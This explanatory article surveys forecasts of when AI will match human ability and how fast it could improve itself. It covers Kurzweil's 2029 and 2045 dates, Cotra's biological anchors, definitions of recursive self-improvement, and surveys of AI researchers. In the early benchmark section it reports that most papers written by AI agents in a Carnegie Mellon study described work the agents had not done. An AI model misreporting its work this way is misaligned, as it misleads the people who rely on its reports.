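# When AI will match human ability, and how fast it could then improve itself

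## What the forecasts are about

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) try to predict when machines will match human ability in every area, and how fast they will improve after that, once AI systems do AI research themselves. The best-known forecast comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects human-level machines by 2029 and a "singularity" in 2045. AI researchers, economists, professional forecasters and AI companies have made many others, and they disagree partly because they are predicting the dates of different events.

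Popular accounts treat four events as one: AI that holds most of what people know, AI that can do everything people do, AI that does AI research without people, and AI far more capable than any person. Only the first has largely happened.

### Knowledge

By early 2023, the best language models already had more general knowledge than any living person, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, show how far models have come since. PhD-level experts get 65% of the questions right and skilled non-experts with web access get 34%, according to *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, a results page from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports a score of 94.3% in February 2026. Anthropic's later Mythos 5 scored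 94%, and Anthropic considers the test saturated, meaning that it no longer separates one strong model from another, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

Humanity's Last Exam is harder. Its 2,500 questions cover mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) cites one question on translating the Palmyrene script of a Roman tombstone and another on the tendons attached to a bone in a hummingbird. The best model at the exam's launch, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%, and by February 2026 the top score was 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest in Artificial Analysis's independent runs with 61.4%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 59.1%. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields only, while the model's 61.4%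 is its score across all fields.

Small differences between such scores mean little, because the test rules vary from run to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 51.4% with web search and code. Safety filters affect scores even more. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when the testing company Vals AI let an older model answer the questions Fable 5 refused, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

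The industry has mostly stopped using both exams. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists them under "Legacy Evaluations". Of the two, the company's overall index keeps only a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, which makes up a tenth of the index. Neither exam in its original form appears in the results table that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 4, or among the GPT-6.2 Astra launch charts that Mowshowitz lists in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Those charts mostly cover coding, office work and scientific work.

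Models do less well at much of human work than at exam questions, which have a known answer and usually get one attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed every time, over repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Models also state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. On a test that combines recall and hallucination into one score from −100 to +100, the best result in November 2026 was 54, according to *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

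The gap widens on long pieces of work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, in eleven fields including chip design, law and biology. The best model scored 12%, but that number depends heavily on how hard the tasks are and does not mean the model has 12% of a professional's ability. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that a Carnegie Mellon University team had given nine AI agents 15 open scientific problems from specialists at US national laboratories, and that none of the 135 resulting papers met all the specialists' conditions. About 114 failed a check of scientific honesty, mostly because they described work that the agents had not done. These counts are rough because the judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the agents tested, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two thirds of the time.

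### All tasks, AI research and superintelligence

The largest surveys of AI researchers ask about human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This strict standard covers both physical work and price, so a machine that matched a surgeon at ten times the cost would fail it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term that usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Forecasters define AGI differently, so a date for it is of little use without the definition. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has its own term, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes this as AI that could automate all white-collar work.

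AI research has its own milestone because it is the occupation that produces better AI, and AI might take it over while still failing at other jobs, such as plumbing. The AI Futures Project calls this milestone the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Put simply, it is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected definitions from 28 publications since 1965 and found that most of the terms never spread beyond the work that coined them. The collection shows that the AI Futures Project changed its definition of SAR. In April 2025, an SAR had to do the best human researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. By December 2025, it had to be 30 times faster, with 30 times more agents, for a total of 900 times the labour.

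The researcher Ajeya Cotra, also in Cunningham's collection, divides the same progression into stages that apply to any sector. At "adequacy", AI can barely keep the sector going without people. At "parity", removing the AI would slow the sector more than removing all the people. At "supremacy", productivity would rise if the people left. The plain version of SAR is close to parity. A forecaster who means adequacy will give an earlier date than one who means supremacy, even if they agree about everything else.

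Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, though usage varies here too. The philosopher David Chalmers defined it as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Mowshowitz uses the word both for a system that can fully automate AI research and for one that can do all digital tasks. A claim that superintelligence might arrive in 2027 is much stronger under Chalmers's definition than under either of Mowshowitz's.

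### Singularity, explosion and takeoff

The word "singularity" got its present sense from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote for a symposium sponsored by NASA. The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier spoken of an approaching singularity in human history, but Vinge thought he meant ordinary technical progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He argued that once minds greater than ours drive progress, they will create still greater minds on a shorter time scale, and people will reach "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules." His definition concerns predictability and includes no growth rate or test for whether the singularity has happened.

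Vinge saw four ways that greater-than-human intelligence could arise: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and he based this mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also wrote that if single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and runaway growth in intelligence would never start.

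Later writers have used "singularity" to mean other things. Kurzweil uses it to mean a vast expansion of intelligence. According to Cunningham, the economist William Nordhaus defined it as the moment when economic growth passes 20% a year.

An intelligence explosion, which Vinge thought would lead there, is self-improvement in which each gain speeds up the next, so that years of progress fit into months or less. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Writers differ on how fast progress must be to count as an explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse write of decades of development in years or months, while others in Cunningham's collection require only several years of AI progress in one year.

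Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast or "hard" takeoff takes months or less, while a slow or "soft" one takes years or decades, which gives institutions time to react. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise.

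Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled about every 15 years, which is a little under 5% a year. So even a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense means an economy growing about four times as fast as the one Hanson described. Read literally, the test also counts a world in which output never doubles that quickly as a fast takeoff, so it only makes sense for people who expect some large acceleration.

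### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the most contested term. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, published a note that sorts the competing uses. All of them involve feedback from what models can do to how models improve. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the term to any such feedback. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it only for AI that develops its successor with full autonomy.

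People can agree on every fact about a company and still disagree about whether RSI is under way there, because they use the term differently. Suppose that a company's AI writes most of its code, research there goes one and a half times as fast as before, and people still choose the projects. On the loosest meaning, RSI has begun. On the super-exponential meaning, it has begun only if the speed-up keeps growing, so that doubling times fall from twelve months to six and then to three, for example, rather than staying at six. On Favaro and Clark's meaning, RSI has not begun yet.

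*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore does not use RSI as a technical term. It examines how strong the feedback is and whether it is enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration". A rough calculation in the paper suggests that in September 2026 the feedback was not strong enough, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

Two other papers keep the term but define it more precisely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the RSI loop can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and computing equipment together, and need not be one program rewriting its own code. AI's growing share in research does not by itself show that the loop sustains itself, and the paper reserves "autonomous" RSI for systems that do most of the work with limited human direction. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a condition that is measurable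 in principle. A system achieves a "recursive gain" if it helps build a next system that is better at improving AI, either because the new system needs less work for an advance of similar size or because it gets a bigger advance out of equal resources. RSI requires such gains to continue along a whole sequence of systems.

### Reading a forecast

A serious forecast spreads probability over many years. For example, a forecaster might give HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2100. Her median is 2035, the year by which she thinks HLMI is as likely as not to have arrived, though she thinks it unlikely to arrive in 2035 itself or in any other single year. She also leaves a 20% chance that it does not arrive this century. Forecasters quote medians partly because an average date makes no sense when HLMI might never arrive. Another forecaster could have the same median but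 give only a 1% chance by 2028, which is a large difference for anyone planning the next two years.

Other forecasts give only the probability that something will happen by a stated year. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. His median is therefore after 2027, but we can't tell from this how long after. Vinge's window is vaguer, because he said he would be surprised by a date outside it but didn't say how unlikely he thought that was.

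Mowshowitz adds that he would be surprised to see nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028 "if we do nothing to slow down". A forecast with that condition can differ from one without it. Suppose a forecaster gives an SAR by 2028 a 60% chance if nobody deliberately slows AI development and a 20% chance if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. Both 60% and 48% accurately reflect her beliefs, and a headline could use either. A slowdown would also delay later events more than earlier ones. According to a rough estimate in the economics newsletter Noahpinion, halving the pace of progress would push an intelligence explosion due in 2028 back to 2030, but one due in 2032 back to 2037.

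The date when AI reaches human level does not determine how fast it will improve afterwards. One person may expect human-level AI in 2028 and then a slow takeoff, with superintelligence only in 2043, because experiments take time and chips are scarce. Another may expect human-level AI only in 2060, because some essential idea is still missing, and then a fast takeoff, with superintelligence within months, because enormous computing power will be available by then. The first person expects superintelligence about 17 years earlier than the second, but also expects to have fifteen years to adjust after AI reaches human level, rather than months.

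The two answers can still affect each other. If AI takes over AI research before it can do other jobs, faster research will let it do those jobs sooner, and Mowshowitz expects an SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI. Someone who expects strong feedback will therefore also forecast an earlier date for HLMI. The two answers are easiest to separate when the date is when AI can do AI research without people, and the speed is how fast AI improves after that.

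## Forecasts from the growth of computing power, including 2045

Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 come from a method that other forecasters used before and after him. They estimate how many calculations per second a human brain performs, plot how much computing a fixed sum of money buys each year, and find the year when that sum buys enough to match the brain. The method only gives a date for the hardware, so a forecast of human-level AI also needs an assumption about how soon people will develop the software.

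Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published an early forecast based on computing power in his book *Mind Children* (1988) and revised it in a 1998 essay. The essay starts from the retina, which detects edges and motion about ten million times a second. A computer needs roughly 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion (10⁹) instructions per second. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina's processing tissue, so Moravec scaled up by that factor and got close to 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. He expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s.

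Others count synapses, the connections between neurons. In *Brain limits*, Merkle multiplies roughly 10¹⁵ synapses by ten impulses a second and gets 10¹⁶ operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expects computing to keep getting cheaper because each generation of a technology provides better tools for making the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns, and his essay of that name (Kurzweil, 2001) includes a small mathematical model of it. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Both then grow exponentially, with a constant doubling time.

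He then adds spending on computing, N, which also grows exponentially, and lets knowledge accumulate in proportion to N × V. In standard notation:

dW/dt = k·N·W, with N = e^(gt), so W = W₀ · exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

Kurzweil thought the prices of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers showed double exponential growth, in which the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. Computer speed per unit cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000, as he also wrote in *Merging of Mind and Machine* in Scientific American. The model does not account for improvements getting harder to find, which would lengthen the doubling time again.

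### The calculation behind 2029

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power as 100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection, or 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. This is close to Merkle's figure partly by luck, because Merkle assumed ten times as many connections, each working at a twentieth of the speed.

For the price of computing, Kurzweil fitted this curve to the twentieth-century data:

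calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The curve gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ for 2023 and 2.3 × 10¹⁶ for 2024, so it crosses the brain estimate between those years. Kurzweil put the crossing "around the year 2023". The curve reaches 2 × 10²⁶ in 2049, enough for ten billion brains, his figure for the whole human race.

In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil moved the hardware date a little earlier. He rounded his estimate of the brain's computing power down to 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much by 2020. His 2029 date comes from allowing until the end of the 2020s for the software, which he hoped to get by reverse-engineering the brain.

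Kurzweil's milestone for 2029 is a computer passing a Turing test, in which it has to converse by text so well that judges can't tell it from a person. He has a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that give each judge two hours with each candidate. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) also quotes him as expecting an AI by 2029 that can "do everything that any human being can do", which is much harder than conversation.

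### If the brain estimate is wrong by a factor of 1,000

Kurzweil argued that even if his estimate of the brain's computing power were off by several orders of magnitude, his forecast dates would move by relatively few years. The table shows the dates his 2001 curve gives for his own estimate and for estimates a thousand times lower and higher.

| Calculations per second per brain | $1,000 buys one brain | $1,000 buys ten billion brains |
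|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹³ | 2014 | 2042 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | 2023 | 2049 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2032 | 2055 |

A thousandfold error moves the first date by nine years and the second by six or seven. The shifts are this small only because the curve is so steep. A thousandfold increase in computing per dollar takes about ten doublings, which is thirteen years if each doubling takes sixteen months and 25 years if each takes two and a half years.

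The estimate could easily be off by that much. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, and concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, though he considered figures several orders of magnitude higher or lower plausible. The number depends heavily on how closely a machine has to copy the biology. The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, a review of Kurzweil's latest book, asks whether copying the network of connections would be enough or the molecular interactions matter too, which would be much harder to simulate.

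### From 2029 to 2045

The later date needs a second calculation. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reconstructed it from the 2005 book in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*:

1. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ calculations per second make 10²⁶ for all of humanity.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ and the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing. That is a billion purchases of $1,000, so each year's new computers add 10²⁶, as much as all living brains together.
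3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶. The same trillion dollars then buys 10³⁵ a year, a billion times the total for humanity.

Kurzweil put the Singularity at the third step because he did not think the second would expand intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts objects that the argument gives no reason for choosing a factor of a billion. A billion may be a reasonable upper limit, but it is unclear why doubling the world's supply of intelligence every year in the 2030s would not already be profoundly disruptive. The calculation also compares the computers made in one year with all existing brains, when it should count all the computers in use, but this matters less because computers last only a few years.

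The speed required between the second and third steps is a bigger problem. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings in about thirteen years, or one every five months. Kurzweil gave a higher starting point in a question-and-answer page for the book, where $1,000 buys the computing power of about a thousand human brains by 2030. Even then, price-performance has to double every eight months until 2045. At a steady one doubling a year, the rate he reported in 2005, the third step would come in 2053 from the higher starting point and in the early 2060s from the lower one. The 2045 date therefore depends on double exponential growth.

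### What Kurzweil changed in 2024

Computing power per dollar has grown more slowly since 2005 than Kurzweil forecast. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, and that price-performance doubles about every sixteen months. Yearly doublings would have given a factor of about 260,000 by 2023, and on his 2001 curve the doubling time would have fallen to eleven months by then.

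In *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), a June interview with Science Friday, Kurzweil put the latest figure at 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. That is about an eightieth of what his 2001 curve gives for 2023. The comparison is rough because the last points on his chart are Google chips. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a review of the book, points out that customers can only rent these chips.

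The same review notes that Kurzweil has cut his estimate of the brain's computing power from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Computing turned out to be about eighty times more expensive than the curve predicted, but this hundredfold cut nearly offsets the difference, so $1,000 still bought roughly one brain's worth of computing in 2023. Kurzweil had already argued for 10¹⁴ in a 1993 debate with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, according to Live Forever Club's *The Singularity is Nearer*, so he did not invent the lower figure to save the date. Still, a forecaster can keep any prediction on schedule by choosing from a range of estimates this wide after the fact.

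By the new figures, enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $740 in 2023, so the remaining wait until 2029 is for software. According to the lawyer Losey (2024), Kurzweil said the models of 2024 were still held back by limited memory for earlier parts of a conversation, weak common sense, and a poor grasp of social nuance. Kurzweil told Science Friday that he was keeping his forecast of 2029 but that AI would probably match human ability sooner.

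Kurzweil also kept 2045, but changed what he expects to happen then. In 2005 he described it as the year in which new machines would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence. Repeating that calculation with his 2024 inputs (a brain at 10¹⁴ computations per second, a doubling every sixteen months and $1 trillion of spending a year) gives a date of about 2067. In the 2024 book, people instead extend their own minds "many millions-fold" by connecting their brains to computers. On the same trend, a million brains' worth of computing would cost about $8,000 in 2045, so the hardware could meet this weaker definition on time.

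The sixteen years between the two dates therefore mostly reflect a forecast about medicine. Kurzweil expects tiny robots in the bloodstream to connect people to machines, and Losey reports that he chose the 2040s partly because regulators might delay the robots. According to the cover text of *The Singularity is Nearer*, AI itself will become superintelligent earlier, during the 2030s, so people who quote 2045 as Kurzweil's date for superintelligence are giving his date for the merger of people and machines.

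Kurzweil kept the same dates in later talks. In October 2024, an interviewer asked him whether self-improving AI would cause an intelligence explosion with a hard takeoff. He said it would not, and that growth would be exponential, according to the machine-generated transcripts in *Ray Kurzweil*. In March 2025, he called 2045 a conservative estimate.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The most elaborate forecast of this type is *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated the cost of training, the process by which a neural network learns its abilities from data, because training is the expensive part of making a modern AI system. Moravec and Kurzweil had instead estimated the cost of a computer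 that could run a brain.

Nobody knew how much training a transformative system would need, so she took several reference points, or anchors, from biology. They are in FLOP, single arithmetic operations:

- **Lifetime.** A brain running at 10¹⁵ operations per second for about 10⁹ seconds, roughly the first 32 years of life, performs 10²⁴ operations. Cotra adjusted this upwards because machines learn less efficiently than children.
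- **Evolution.** The nervous systems of all our ancestors together performed about 10⁴¹.
- **Genome.** A network has about as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes.
- **Neural networks.** A network runs at about the brain's speed, and its need for training data follows the patterns seen in machine learning. Cotra made three versions of this anchor, which differ in how long the system has to act before it finds out whether it did well: seconds to minutes, hours to days, or weeks to years.

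She gave about two thirds of the weight to the three neural-network versions and only 5% to the lifetime anchor. She then estimated when somebody could afford the training. In her central forecast, the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion around 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of about 1% of GDP. The median date was around 2050.

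Together, these trends double the effective computing power of the largest training run 1.3 times a year, or 0.8 times a year once spending stops growing. The unadjusted lifetime figure and the evolution figure differ by 17 orders of magnitude, or 56 doublings, which would take between 43 and 71 years at those rates. So the median depended more on how Cotra weighted the anchors than on the trends.

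The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the anchors provide almost no information, because evolution, brains and machine learning use computation in entirely different ways. A defender can reply that a very uncertain estimate is still better than none, because the report gives reasons to doubt both a forecast of 2025 and the claim that such AI is impossible this century.

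In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability by 2036 from about 15% to 35%. She now had a narrower milestone in mind, AI that automates AI research, and thought it more likely that training with quick feedback would be enough to reach it.

Cotra's assumptions about hardware and spending were close to later estimates, but algorithms improved much faster than she assumed. The research institute Epoch AI found in 2022 that the price-performance of graphics chips, the main hardware for AI, had doubled about every two and a half years, as she assumed. In 2024, it estimated that the cost of the largest training runs would pass $1 billion in 2027, which is close to her spending path. It also estimated that year that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, the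 computing needed falls by a factor of 1,000 in under seven years, compared with 20 to 30 years on Cotra's assumption. Correcting only this input and keeping her anchors would give a much earlier date.

The anchors are harder to check. Google's language model PaLM, trained in 2022, used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in training, more than the unadjusted lifetime figure, but it did not transform the economy. That counts against the lowest estimate but does not show whether the other anchors are right.

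### Objections to the method

Kurzweil agreed in 2001 that hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and his forecast for the software rests on brain science. He argued that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year and that working models of brain regions followed soon after the data. In 2005 he called it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts points out that he never compared the pace of this research with that of hardware, so his argument gives no reason to expect both to be ready in the same decade.

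Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known case against Kurzweil in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They described a "complexity brake", in which progress slows because the more researchers learn about a system like the brain, the more specialised knowledge and elaborate theories they need to go further. Kurzweil replied that the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes, limits how complicated the brain's design can be, and that most of the brain repeats the same patterns. But the design could still be hard to understand, because the genome only produces a brain with the help of cell chemistry and years of experience, which those bytes don't describe.

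Neither side foresaw how the software would be developed. The language models of the 2020s are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, and building them did not require a model of the whole brain, which nobody has. Allen and Greaves were right that brain research would be slow, but its pace mattered less than they thought. The outcome supports a different argument for watching hardware, which Kurzweil makes in the 2024 book: cheaper hardware lets people make old ideas work. In 1964 Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early single-layer neural network, told Kurzweil that adding layers would fix its failures. The idea only became practical in the 2010s, after computing had become billions of times cheaper. That is a good reason to expect software to follow hardware, but the delay in this case was about half a century, and the price trend does not predict how long the next one will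 be.

Other critics doubt the trend itself. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose list of historical milestones Kurzweil had used as data, argued in 2006 that natural growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology. He expected Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, to end by 2019, but he argued that a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off. Computing had already passed from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

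That reply rests on only four handovers from one technology to the next, and it doesn't show that the next technology will arrive on time or improve as fast. Growth has continued so far, as Kurzweil predicted, but it hasn't kept speeding up as he expected. His evidence for other technologies is weaker still, since *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* accuses him of cherry-picking examples and leaving out the many technologies that did not improve exponentially.

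### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil claims that 86% of his 147 predictions since the 1990s were accurate, according to *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions*. The figure comes from his own 2010 review of his forecasts for 2009. He rated 115 entirely correct and another 12 essentially correct.

Independent graders were harsher. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers judge 172 predictions for 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. A little over 40% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", and about as many were "false" or "weakly false". When Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019, graders judged more than half plainly false.

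Part of the gap comes from vague wording. Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray* lists a prediction that a $1,000 personal computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second in 2009. The main processors of 2009 fell far short of that, but a $300 graphics card from 2008 could do a trillion simple operations per second. A lenient grader could reasonably call the prediction right, and a strict one could reasonably call it wrong.

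His hardware forecasts that give a number and a date are easier to check. In 2005 he expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second around the end of the decade, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He also expected $1,000 to buy that speed by 2020, but by his own later price figures, $1,000 bought about a seventieth of it in 2023.

Kurzweil's forecast that AI will match human ability by 2029 is still open. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who held five-minute text conversations with both OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and a real person picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. GPT-4.5 therefore passed a short Turing test four years before Kurzweil's date, which most experts in 1999 would have called impossible. Kapor's two-hour interviews are a harder test, and doing everything that any person can do is harder still.

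## Surveys of AI researchers and of the public

Another way to forecast human-level AI is to ask AI researchers when they expect it. They know the technology well, but few have practised forecasting. Their combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2061 in 2016 and had moved to 2042 by 2024. The forecast also depends heavily on wording. In 2023, their combined dates for two descriptions of nearly the same event were 69 years apart.

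### The main surveys

Müller and Bostrom conducted an often-cited early survey in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked people at AI conferences, members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited AI authors when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. 170 of those invited (31%) answered, and the median date for a 50% chance was 2040.

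The computer scientist Toby Walsh pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from the list of most-cited authors. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on AGI, and people who work on AGI probably expect it sooner than their colleagues do. The most-cited authors gave a median of 2050.

The longest series of surveys began in 2016, and its newest results appeared in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Each round goes to researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted for the 2016 round answered. They had published at two machine learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. In 2022 the organisers invited a random half of the authors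 at the same two conferences. The 2023 round expanded to six conferences and journals and paid participants $50 each, which brought in 2,778 people, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. For the newest round, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and got 2,052 answers. They kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio.

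The main question in every round is when HLMI will be feasible. In 2023 the organisers told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what machines could do rather than what people would adopt. Respondents also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so their dates don't account for the chance that, for example, a war delays research.

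In late 2019, a separate team put a similar question to 2,652 researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2018, and 524 answered. The team's definition, in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), was slightly easier to meet because it covered "every or almost every task" and set no condition on cost.

| Survey and year of fieldwork | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of human-level AI | 50% chance that machines can do all occupations |
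|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040 (most professions) | not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | 524 | 20% | 2060 (almost every task) | – |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

A machine could do most professions as well as a typical worker long before it could do every task better and more cheaply than anyone, so the difference between the first row and the later ones does not show that researchers became more cautious after 2013. The AI Impacts rows can be compared with each other, apart from small differences in how the organisers calculated the dates. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, for instance, first gave the 2022 result as 2059.

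Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by only a year. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months before the 2023 round, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

The wider sample did not cause the 2023 jump. Grace and colleagues compared authors from the two original conferences with authors from the newly added venues, and the two groups' HLMI dates differed by about three months. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Among respondents who named the years themselves, the average wait for a 50% chance of HLMI, excluding the most extreme answers, fell by 12.5 years (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4).

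Researchers sometimes revise their forecasts to later dates. The 2019 team contacted some of the 2016 participants again and found that their combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small to rule out chance.

### All tasks or all occupations

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In the combined forecasts, HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and full automation of labor by 2116.

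These dates are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. Similarly, respondents expected the job of AI researcher to be fully automated after HLMI arrives, even though HLMI would be able to do everything AI researchers do.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questionnaires. Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science continues undisturbed. Before answering the occupations question, people also estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an existing job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may remind people of obstacles that they overlook when asked about "every task". The jobs they named as among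 the last were most often in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, so many respondents picked work similar to their own.

Researchers may also read "every task" in the definition of HLMI less literally than it is meant. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that within 25 years AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, and that within 50 years it could do 99% of them. If the last few per cent of tasks take that long, someone thinking of most tasks will give a much earlier date for HLMI than someone thinking of the hardest ones.

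A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. The organisers gave half the respondents three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked how many years it would take for HLMI to reach each. They gave the other half three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and asked for the probability of HLMI within each. In 2023, the first group's answers reached a 50% chance after 17 years, in 2040, and the second group's after 34 years, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers.

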